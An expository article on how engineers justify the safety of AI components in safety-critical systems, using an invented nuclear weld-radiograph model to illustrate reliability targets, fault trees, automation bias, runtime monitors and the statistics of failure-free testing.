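# Reliability Arguments and Assurance Cases for AI Components in Safety-Critical Systems

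## What has to be justified, and the two ways of arguing for it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people, wreck equipment or property, or damage the environment. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) lists healthcare, defence, aviation and petrochemicals as fields where such systems are common. They are also common in nuclear power and on the railways. Before such a system goes into service, its owner usually has to persuade a regulator that it is safe enough. This is harder when the system includes an AI component, meaning a trained machine-learning model and the software immediately around it. The component might pick out pedestrians in a camera image, predict whether a patient can come off a ventilator, or look for flaws in an image of a weld. Other equipment or people then act on its output.

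Engineers have two established ways of arguing that such a component is safe enough. In a reliability argument, they rely mainly on an estimate of how often the component fails, given with a stated statistical confidence, and compare it with a tolerable limit. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The two approaches can be used together. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note that assurance cases typically support claims about reliability, and they treat the case as a way to organise the results of reliability modelling alongside those of safety analysis. The practical question is therefore how much of the justification rests on a measured failure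 rate.

### An invented example: reading weld radiographs

Suppose a nuclear site welds its pipes together and takes a radiograph, an image made with X-rays or gamma rays, of each weld. A bad weld may contain pores (small gas bubbles), wormholes (long gas cavities) or lack of fusion, where the metal has not bonded. The site trains a model on past radiographs labelled by experienced inspectors, so that it flags any new radiograph showing a significant defect. This is supervised learning, in which training fits a model to labelled examples so that it can label new ones. The model does not change once it is in use. A human inspector also reads every radiograph and decides whether the weld passes. If the model and the inspector both miss a defect, the weld goes into service and may leak radioactive material.

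The example is loosely based on a use case that UK regulators examined in 2025 and 2026. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, announced a joint trial with industry, it named the interpretation of weld radiographs as a possible test case (ONR, 2025). ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the application, which came from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. One AI component sorts films into cleared and defective, and another sorts the defects into acceptable and actionable. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, at 95% confidence. Good manufacturing leaves few real defects to learn from. The developers also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the tests could measure how often the models missed defects but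 not how often they raised false alarms on sound welds.

The invented version differs from the real one mainly in what the human does. In the real proposal, a radiographer reviews the films with actionable defects but only samples the cleared ones, so a second reader will usually not see a defect that the AI misses. In the invented example, every film has a second reader, which strongly affects how reliable the model needs to be.

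### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

Engineers building ordinary software for a critical task specify what the program must do, design it, code it and check each stage against the one before. If the program behaves incorrectly, they look for the line of code or design decision responsible and correct it. Most software assurance consists of preventing and finding such faults. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, explains why this routine fails for AI.

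A trained model's behaviour comes from data. Nobody at the weld site writes a rule for telling a pore from a scratch on the film. Instead, training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the inspectors' labels, so the labelled films in effect become the specification. If the inspectors mislabelled a batch, or the collection has no example of some defect, that mistake or gap passes into the model regardless of the written requirements.

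The written requirements are incomplete. "Flag every significant defect" states the purpose well enough, but two competent inspectors may disagree about a faint mark, and no document gives the right answer for every possible film. Adelard remarks that if someone could state the correct output for all inputs, they could probably write the program without AI. So nobody can list in advance all the ways the model might fail.

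No one can trace a failure to a line of the design, either. When the model accepts a weld with lack of fusion, there is no faulty instruction to repair, and Adelard regards even the word "fault" as contestable here. The developers can add films and retrain the model, but retraining changes its behaviour on all inputs, including films it used to classify correctly, and may well introduce new mistakes.

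These properties affect the two arguments differently. The model's misses are systematic in principle, because the same film produces the same miss each time. But nobody can describe the set of films that cause misses, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the misses as random. A reliability argument can then start by treating films as if they arrive by chance, with a certain fraction causing a miss. However, the irregularity of the misses also weakens the evidence from tests. Correct results from a well-behaved function at two nearby points give some reason to expect correct results between them, but a trained model may fail on a film that differs only slightly from two it handled correctly. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give the necessary confidence in an AI component.

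That conclusion is about AI components in general, and how strongly it applies depends on the task and on how much confidence the application needs. Showing that a component catches nine defects in ten takes far less testing than showing that it misses no more than one in 100,000. ONR notes that people can check the findings of a model that only looks for defects in radiographs more easily than those of a generative model with many uses.

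### Failure, reliability and safety

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. The paper defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Complex systems can rarely be free of all danger, so working definitions of safety are usually based on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, and on how much risk is acceptable.

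Engineers measure reliability in two main ways. For a function that runs continuously, such as the vision system of a moving car, they use a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour or per year. For a function needed only when a particular event occurs, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails the next time it is needed. In the weld example, a demand is a film that shows a significant defect, and the pfd is the chance that the model misses it. If 100 defective welds reach the model in a year and its pfd is 0.1, it will miss ten of them on average. The pfd excludes false alarms on sound welds, which need a separate measure.

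A pfd belongs to a component in a particular use. Suppose that 80% of the site's significant defects are pores, 15% are wormholes and 5% are lack of fusion, and that the model misses 1%, 2% and 30% of them respectively. Then

pfd = (0.80 × 0.01) + (0.15 × 0.02) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.026.

Now the site changes its welding process, pores fall to 65% of the defects and lack of fusion rises to 20%. The same sum gives 0.0695, more than two and a half times as high, although nobody has touched the model. The frequencies in the sum are part of the operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Dong and colleagues give the general form for a classifier as

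λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx,

where Op(x) is the probability density of input x in use and I(x) equals 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 if it does not. They call λ the probability of misclassification per random input and describe it as a natural extension of the pfd. It counts every misclassification, so for the weld model it would include the false alarms unless the analyst left them out.

A component with a low pfd can still be unsafe, and a high pfd does not rule out safe use. For example, a weld model might miss only one in a thousand of the defects it is required to find, yet pass a cracked weld because the people who wrote the site's requirements did not expect that steel to crack and left out fine cracks. Avižienis and colleagues would still call this a failure, since their definition includes failures caused by a specification that did not adequately describe the system's purpose.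 But a test that scores the model against the written requirements will not record it. The model's good record may even add to the danger if it leads the inspector to read the films less carefully.

A much worse model might miss one defect in ten and raise an alarm on a third of the sound welds. If the inspector reads each film with full care before looking at the model's output, a miss leaves the site no worse off than without the model, and a false alarm wastes some time. The site can use this model safely because of the arrangements around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) insist in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety in this sense is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

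The accident record they cite supports the distinction. In their account, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step at which engineers show that the design and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that did not cover the hazards. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. AI components make verification harder because it depends on understanding how the product works in every circumstance, and engineers can seldom understand learned behaviour that well. Writing requirements that cover the hazards remains as hard as before.

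### The two arguments in outline

A reliability argument for the weld model, in its simplest form, goes like this:

1. The site can tolerate a model that misses up to one significant defect in ten.
2. On a large set of test films that resemble the site's real work, the model missed far fewer than that.
3. With 95% confidence, therefore, its pfd is below one in ten.

An assurance case for the same model might begin as follows:

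1. Claim: the model is acceptably safe as an aid to the inspector, for these welds on this site.
2. Argument: the claim holds if the requirements are right, if the model meets them now and if it will go on meeting them.
3. Evidence: a hazard analysis, records of where the films and labels came from, test results, and a plan for checking the model in use.

The three conditions in the assurance case follow the mock cases that ONR and its partners used in their workshops. Test results support both arguments. An assurance case can depend on a reliability argument. In the framework that Dong and colleagues propose, the top claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe, and one branch below it ends in a claim about the component's probability of misclassification. A reliability argument also depends on assumptions that the test films resemble the site's real work and that their labels are correct,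 which cannot be determined from the count of misses. Anyone who defends a reliability argument in full has to provide reasons and records for these assumptions, and so writes at least a small assurance case.

The arguments have different origins. Reliability engineering developed around electromechanical equipment, in which most accidents came from a part breaking. Engineers could measure how often relays, pumps and valves broke, and they combined these figures to estimate how often the whole would fail. This method suits software poorly, because software does not wear out and its dangerous behaviour often comes from mistaken requirements. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) treats reliability engineering as one of three general approaches to safety, along with system safety and industrial safety engineering, and says the choice among them depends on the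 kind of industry and system.

Kaas and Habli recount that regulators in the petrochemical, nuclear and railway industries long issued specific technical requirements and revised them after accidents. The requirements lagged behind the technology, and companies learned to comply without understanding their own risks. Major accidents and the privatisation of public industries helped shift responsibility to manufacturers and operators, who had to show that they understood and controlled their risks. British nuclear regulation now requires safety cases, and British defence regulation asks for them. The offshore oil industry had to adopt them after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. Safety practice improved over these decades, but Kaas and Habli do not credit safety cases alone, since companies also took safety more seriously and managed it more actively. They also hold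 that the conclusion of even a sound safety case may be false.

An operator's freedom to choose between the arguments depends on the style of regulation. Prescriptive regulation specifies in detail what an operator must do, while goal-setting regulation specifies what the operator must achieve and leaves the method open. UK nuclear law is largely goal-setting. TÜV UK (2022) attributes this to the variety of sites that ONR oversees, from reactors and fuel factories to waste stores and defence establishments, for which detailed rules would be slow and very expensive to write. ONR believes that its regime can accommodate AI more easily than a prescriptive one, which must wait for standards to mature. However, inspectors under goal-setting law often judge an operator against established good practice. For AI in nuclear plants that practice is still forming, so the owner of the weld model must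 justify the method as well as the result.

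## Setting the safety target for the AI component

Engineers base the safety target for an AI component on the harm that the whole system could do. They identify the hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable, and derive the component's maximum allowable failure probability. A general standard, such as the 90% probability of detection that the nuclear industry uses for weld defects, may be too lax or too strict for a particular site.

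### From hazards to a tolerable risk

Dong and colleagues start with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of specialists takes each function of the system and applies guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to find ways it could go wrong. For the weld model, "no" could mean that the model fails to flag a film that shows a defect, and "too much" could mean that it raises too many false alarms. The team records the causes, consequences and possible mitigations of each deviation. A mitigation may bring its own safety requirements, so the team repeats the study when it adds one.

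*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) argues that a safety case cannot rest on an analysis of a robot's behaviour that ignores its task and location. The paper also presents hazard analysis as a way to avoid over-engineering, because autonomy does not always require a new safeguard.

How much risk is tolerable depends on the country and the industry, and Dong and colleagues list several principles for deciding it. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and US regulators require a new medical device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so even after meeting a numerical limit, the operator must take any further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For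 many systems that contain machine learning, Dong and colleagues expect average human performance to be the most promising benchmark.

The choice of principle can change the target a great deal. Suppose that an inspector working alone misses 0.05 of the significant defects. (This figure and all the others for the weld site are invented.) If single reading is the existing practice, a rule of "at least as good as now" would let the new system miss 0.05 as well. A target based on consequences might be much stricter. Say that the site produces 100 defective welds a year, that one missed defect in ten leads to a leak, and that the site can tolerate one such leak in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. The inspection system may then miss at most

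0.01 / (100 × 0.1) = 0.001

significant defects per defective weld.

### Dividing the risk with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an unwanted event at the top. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen together, and their probabilities multiply. HAZOP findings do not convert directly into a tree because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences, so Dong and colleagues first link each cause to its consequences through a chain of intermediate events. Analysts can then work upwards from known component failures or downwards from the tolerable risk, and they try several ways of dividing the risk among components to find a practical one. If the model cannot meet its target, the developers retrain it or improve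 another component.

At the weld site the top event is a significant defect that passes inspection. It happens when the model and the inspector both miss the defect, so an AND gate joins the two misses. A fuller tree would include other routes, such as a film filed under the wrong weld, and each would use up part of the 0.001. The example gives all of it to the two readers:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(inspector misses, given that the model misses).

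If the model and the inspector err independently, the inspector misses 0.05 of the defects that the model misses, the same fraction as of any other defects. To meet the target of 0.001, the model may then miss up to 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02 of defects. But suppose the inspector misses 0.3 of the defects that the model misses. The model may then miss only 0.001 / 0.3, or about 0.0033, which takes roughly six times as many test films to demonstrate. A site that assumed independence and accepted a model with a pfd of 0.02 would miss 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 of its defects, six times the target. If the inspector misses everything the model misses, the model has to meet the target by itself.

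Engineers often place such figures on the scale of safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable equipment:

| Safety integrity level | Average pfd |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 |

The change from 0.02 to 0.0033 would move the weld model from the SIL 1 band to the SIL 2 band, but the comparison is loose. The bands apply to functions called on no more than about once a year, and for busier functions the standard uses dangerous failures per hour. A SIL also belongs to a complete safety function, from sensor to final action, and it carries design and verification requirements that a low pfd alone does not satisfy.

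### Why the inspector's misses depend on the model's

There are two reasons to expect the inspector to do worse than usual on the defects that the model misses. A faint defect may be hard for both to see, and the model's output may influence the inspector. The second effect is called automation bias, in which people rely inappropriately on automated output and check less themselves. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, distinguishes errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Errors of omission are the main concern at the weld site.

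Most of the measurements come from medicine. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the films showed lung cancer. The radiologists worked unaided in the first session and saw results presented as an AI program's output in the other three. A researcher had actually chosen those results and had labelled four of the cancers normal. The analysis left out one radiologist who doubted the cover story. The other five missed 2.7% of those four cancers unaided and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the wrong label. Because they seldom missed these cancers unaided, shared difficulty cannot explain the rise.

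The figures are imprecise because they come from five readers and four films. The 95% confidence interval around the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The invented 0.3 for the weld inspector is in the same range, but data from chest films cannot establish the figure for welds. Bernstein and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which one group read mammograms with a computer aid and another group read them without it. When the aid missed a cancer, 21% of the aided readers detected it, compared with 46% of the unaided readers. More than half of the unaided readers also missed these cancers, which suggests that shared difficulty and automation bias both contributed.

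Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists' accuracy in deciding what to do next was 84.0% with correct advice and 67.3% with deliberately wrong advice. Diagnostic accuracy dropped markedly among early-stage trainees but held steady among advanced ones. The results differ on how far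 experience helps, so a site could not safely assume that it removes the effect.

Evidence from industrial inspection is thinner and more mixed. In Bertović's *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), participants who evaluated inspection data with an automated aid agreed with some of its errors and rejected some of its correct information, mostly about the size of defects. In another of her experiments, two people checked the same data in turn. The first worked as hard as when alone, and the second performed better after hearing that the first was more experienced, although Bertović had expected each to make less effort because of the other. A second reader therefore does not necessarily make people careless, though she notes that limitations of the method may partly explain the result.

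The site can reduce the dependence by having the inspector record a verdict before seeing the model's output. This does not help with defects that are hard for both the inspector and the model to detect, and it is not enough if the inspector can change the verdict afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, participants gave a diagnosis before and after AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. A weld site could address this by requiring every recorded defect to stand until a third person has reviewed it.

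The fraction of the model's misses that the inspector also misses may change as the model improves. Stein argues that people who use an aid that is right 95% of the time may learn that checking is usually unnecessary. Suppose that retraining cuts the weld model's miss rate from 0.0033 to 0.002, but the inspector comes to trust the model more and the fraction rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The system's miss rate is still 0.001, so retraining has not improved it. The site therefore has to measure the inspector's performance on the model's misses under normal working conditions, and measure it again later. Asking inspectors how they would behave is a poor substitute. Stein reports that pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so in a simulator.

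### Hard limits and runtime monitors

Engineers can reduce how reliable a model needs to be by putting simpler equipment around it. One way is to put a hard limit on the output, such as a maximum value in conventional software or a physical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far. If every output within the limits is safe, the safety argument does not need a failure rate for the model. Adelard points out that this only makes the risk tolerable, because a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe. To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the owner must also show that the AI component is preferable to conventional alternatives.

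Another way is to add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the AI component during use and blocks or replaces unsafe outputs. Anderson and Dennis describe a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel and steers partly by machine learning. The hazard is a collision with the pond or its contents. Whisker-like feelers around the robot press switches on contact, which cuts the power to its propellers. This guard has its own sensors and is independent of the robot's control system. It is also simple enough for engineers to justify a failure probability for it, which Anderson and Dennis consider infeasible at present for the machine-learning components.

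In a hypothetical example, if the site can tolerate one collision in 100 years and the guard fails once in 1,000 demands, the navigation software can head for a collision up to ten times a year without exceeding that limit. The software still needs a modest reliability claim, because frequent stops would wear out the switches and tempt operators to disable them. Stopping the robot also rules out some things the AI could do, such as steering around the obstacle.

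Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for AI components, and each has limits:

- An environment monitor checks that the inputs lie within the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. It can easily check a temperature range, but "suitable lighting" in an image is much harder to define. Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs depend on the training data, as the model itself does, and Adelard advises against relying on them heavily.
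- A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the model. Many models produce a confidence value, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.
- A behaviour monitor keeps the outputs within bounds that engineers know to be safe. Tight bounds are easier to check, but they remove some of the benefit of using AI.

An environment monitor could help at the weld site. Suppose that one defective weld in ten has a badly exposed film, and that the model misses 11% of the defects on those films and 1% on the rest. Its overall pfd is (0.1 × 0.11) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.02. A simple check of film density could send the badly exposed films to two human readers. The model would then handle only the other films, with a pfd of 0.01. The site would have to show separately that the two readers can meet the target on the badly exposed films.

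No such check will find a missed defect on a well-exposed film. The model outputs either "defect" or "clear", and "clear" is correct for most welds, so bounds on the output cannot exclude it. Adelard calls such errors plausible but wrong. To recognise one, a monitor would have to determine whether the weld is sound, which is the task the site needs the model for, so the remaining protection is the inspector.

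### Grading risk without a failure rate

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, offers another way to decide how much assurance a component needs. One of its two risk tables uses autonomy:

| Level of autonomy | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| Informative: supplies information to operators | Low |
| Advisory: suggests actions that people must accept | Low |
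| Limited control: takes simple actions within set limits | Medium |
| Fully autonomous: plans and carries out complex actions | High |

These ratings are relative. Adelard cautions that even an advisory system can pose a high risk if it could mislead operators making a critical decision.

The other table combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with the chance of noticing it. A detectable failure is obvious to a person or easy for a conventional monitor to catch. An undetectable one is likely to go unnoticed until it affects other parts of the plant, often because the output is plausible but wrong.

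| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The two tables differ widely on the weld model. It only advises, so its risk is low in the autonomy table. But a missed defect looks just like a correct "clear", so the other table gives a high rating if the pipe's integrity matters greatly to safety. Adelard designed the tables for control and instrumentation systems in operating plant, so weld inspection is somewhat outside their intended use. The higher rating still seems the better guide, since the harm comes from a miss that nobody notices.

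Adelard leaves failure frequency out of the second table because it may be hard to determine for AI. For example, it may be very difficult to estimate how often a model will fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that frequency may change when developers retrain the model on operating data. Leaving it out makes the table usable early in a project, before anyone has test results, but a model that misses one defect in ten then gets the same rating as one that misses one in 10,000. The table can therefore help a regulator decide how much evidence to ask for, but it cannot replace a numerical target where one is feasible. The weld model is a fairly good candidate for such a target because its task is narrow and it does not change in use.

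### Writing the requirement

A figure of 0.0033 is not yet something that a tester can check. The site also has to say which welds, which defects and which conditions it covers. With the invented figures, the main requirements might be:

1. On the listed types of pipe weld, radiographed by the listed method, the model shall miss no more than one in 300 significant defects, with each type of defect weighted by how often it occurs at the site. The supplier shall show this with 95% confidence.
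2. The model shall flag no more than one in ten sound welds.
3. The inspector shall miss no more than 30% of the defects that the model misses.

The site must define "significant" by the type and size of defect. It may also need a separate limit for each type. If lack of fusion makes up 5% of the defects, a model that caught every other defect could miss one in 15 lack-of-fusion defects and still meet the overall limit. That would be a poor result if lack of fusion is the defect most likely to cause a leak.

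The limit on false alarms is for safety as well as convenience. Adelard notes that frequent false alarms can stress operators and undermine their confidence in the system. The site is responsible for meeting the requirement on the inspector, since the model's developer does not control how the inspector works. If the site cannot meet it, the model's limit of one in 300 is too lax.

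## Showing a failure rate by testing

The weld model may miss no more than one significant defect in 300, and its supplier must show this with 95% confidence. The most direct evidence is a test in which the model reads films of welds with known defects and a tester counts the misses. Engineers call this statistical testing if they pick the test cases at random, with the same probabilities as in real use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a handbook for the European Space Agency's suppliers, describes it as the only kind of testing that directly supports an estimate of reliability. The calculations below assume that the test cases represent real use, which is hard to establish for a trained model.

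### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose that the model misses a fraction p of the defects, and that each test film is an independent random draw from the defects it will meet. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a poor model may therefore get through a short test by luck. The tester guards against this by making n so large that a model exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

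(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

A model worse than the limit has an even smaller chance of passing. If n tests produce no failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below p. The required n is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p for small p because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Limit on the pfd | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
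|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 236 |
| 1/300 | 898 | 1,422 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The first row corresponds to the nuclear industry's existing standard for weld inspection, and the weld model's limit takes about 31 times as many tests. The last column comes from requiring that a component at the limit has at most a 5% chance of failing either once or not at all:

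(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

Before starting, the tester has to decide how many misses to allow. Suppose a tester plans 149 tests to show that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.02, sees one miss, and carries on to 236 tests without another. A model with a pfd of exactly 0.02 would pass under this rule about 7.5% of the time, because it has two chances to pass, so the real confidence is about 92.5% rather than 95%.

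A model has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. One that misses one defect in 600, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 898 tests without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it could miss no more than about one in 8,500. Allowing one miss in 1,422 tests raises the first model's chance from 22% to 31%, so a supplier may prefer a longer test that tolerates a few misses. Such a test suits an AI component because, as Dong and colleagues agree with earlier work, every practical application accepts some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a wrong output is below a threshold, not that it is zero.

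### Finding enough defective welds

These numbers can be easy to reach if a computer can generate the test cases. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a software-based system that had to shut down a nuclear reactor in dangerous conditions, with a pfd of no more than 0.001. Showing this at 99% confidence takes 4,603 failure-free demands. The plan was to run 5,000 on the utility's simulator, which could produce demands with realistic frequencies.

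The weld site has no such simulator. Each test needs a weld with a defect confirmed by other means. At 100 defective welds a year, 898 tests would use up nine years of defects and leave none for training. Testing to a limit of 0.02 would take a year and a half, and testing to a limit of 0.001 would take 30 years. The site could borrow films from other sites or make specimens with deliberate defects, but it would then have to show that those defects are as hard to see as the ones in its own welds.

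A supplier short of welds might take several radiographs of each one, but the formula multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if the test results are independent. A large pore that is obvious in one image of a weld will probably be obvious in the others, and a faint lack of fusion will probably be faint in all of them. Suppose the supplier takes ten images of each of 90 defective welds, giving 900 images for the 898-test plan. In the extreme case, the model gives the same verdict on every image of a weld. The supplier has then run only 90 tests, and 90 passes show with 95% confidence that the pfd is below about 0.033, which is ten times the limit. The 900 images are actually equivalent to somewhere between 90 and 900 tests. Unless the supplier can measure how closely the results for one weld agree, it is safest to count each weld once. The same applies to copies of a film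 that software has rotated or brightened.

Littlewood and Wright call independence an idealisation even for the reactor, but consider it reasonable there because real demands would be far apart in time and the system would probably restart without retaining anything from the previous demand. The weld model also retains nothing from one film to the next, so any dependence comes from the choice of films. Defects in different welds can share a cause. If one badly adjusted machine made 40 of the defective welds in a single week, their films might look almost as alike as repeated images of one weld.

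The number of tests needed also depends on the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was correct. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight point out in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that most analyses assume testers observe every failure, which is rarely true in practice. At the weld site, the model might flag a film because of a harmless scratch and overlook the lack of fusion beside it. A tester who checks only whether the model raised a flag would record a success. If the tester notices 90% of the misses, the number of tests needed rises from 898 to 998.

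### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

The 95% in these calculations means that a component whose pfd is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular component is within the limit, because in classical statistics the pfd is a fixed but unknown number, and the probability applies to the results that repeated tests would give.

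Bayesian analysis does give a probability for the pfd itself. In exchange, the assessor has to supply a prior distribution, which describes what he or she believed about the pfd before the test. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, introduced formulas that combine such beliefs with the results of random tests. Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r failures in n tests, the updated distribution has a density proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. If there were no failures, the probability that the pfd is below a limit p₀ is

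P(pfd < p₀) = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹.

For a probability of 95%, this gives 148 tests for a limit of 0.02 and 897 for 1/300, in each case one test fewer than the classical answer. Statisticians call the Bayesian limit a credible bound and the classical one a confidence bound. They are nearly equal here because the prior is uniform. That prior implies a 50% chance that the pfd is above 0.5, which few people would believe of a model that had already done well in its developer's own tests. Good grounds for optimism would reduce the number of tests needed, and grounds for suspicion would increase it. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, then assumes the least favourable prior that fits them.

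A distribution for the pfd can also be used to predict future performance. With the uniform prior, the chance of no failure in the next m demands after n successes is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 898 successes, the weld model has a 90% chance of catching all of the next year's 100 significant defects. Littlewood and Wright prefer to state a safety requirement as a prediction of this kind rather than as a bound on the pfd. A 99% bound of 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that the pfd is higher, possibly much higher, so they consider it dangerously misleading to treat the pfd as 0.001.

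If the software fails a test, the developer has to repair it, because a nuclear regulator would not license software with a known fault. Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test after the repair can be too lenient. With the uniform prior, the reactor software needs 4,602 failure-free demands at first. If it fails on the 1,000th, it needs another 5,635 failure-free demands after the repair, because an early failure suggests that the software is poor. If it fails on the last demand, it needs only another 2,033.

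This calculation assumes that the repair leaves the pfd no worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could make it much worse, and the assumption is especially hard to defend for a retrained model, whose behaviour may change on any film. The weld supplier should probably treat a retrained model as a new one and test it on fresh welds, since the developers may have adjusted it to suit the old test films. If the test allows no misses, a single miss could therefore require another nine years of defects from the site.

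### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

For a component that runs continuously, hours take the place of tests. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives

t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing, or four months of continuous running. A familiar limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets this limit takes three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 342 years.

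In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) do not consider the aircraft limit unreasonable. They note that it leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems. They allow that good designers might meet the limit, but argue that nobody would know this until the system had been in use for a very long time.

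An assessor with no prior opinion about the failure rate λ can represent this with a uniform prior on λ. After the system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of it surviving another t hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore one half, so an assessor who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

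A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but the conclusion then comes mostly from the belief. In one example, an assessor wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but tests it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini then look for other evidence that could justify such a strong belief, and find none that is sufficient:

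- A development method may have succeeded on every earlier product. After n successes out of n, an assessor with no prior opinion of the method should give the next product a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of succeeding, which is only 11/12 after ten successes.
- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.
- Finding and repairing faults gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

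An assessor who combines all of this with a long failure-free test can make a somewhat stronger claim, but it still falls several orders of magnitude short of the aircraft limit.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by classical methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. If testers ran 10,000 copies of a system that just met this limit, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested and repaired a program. To meet the limit, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

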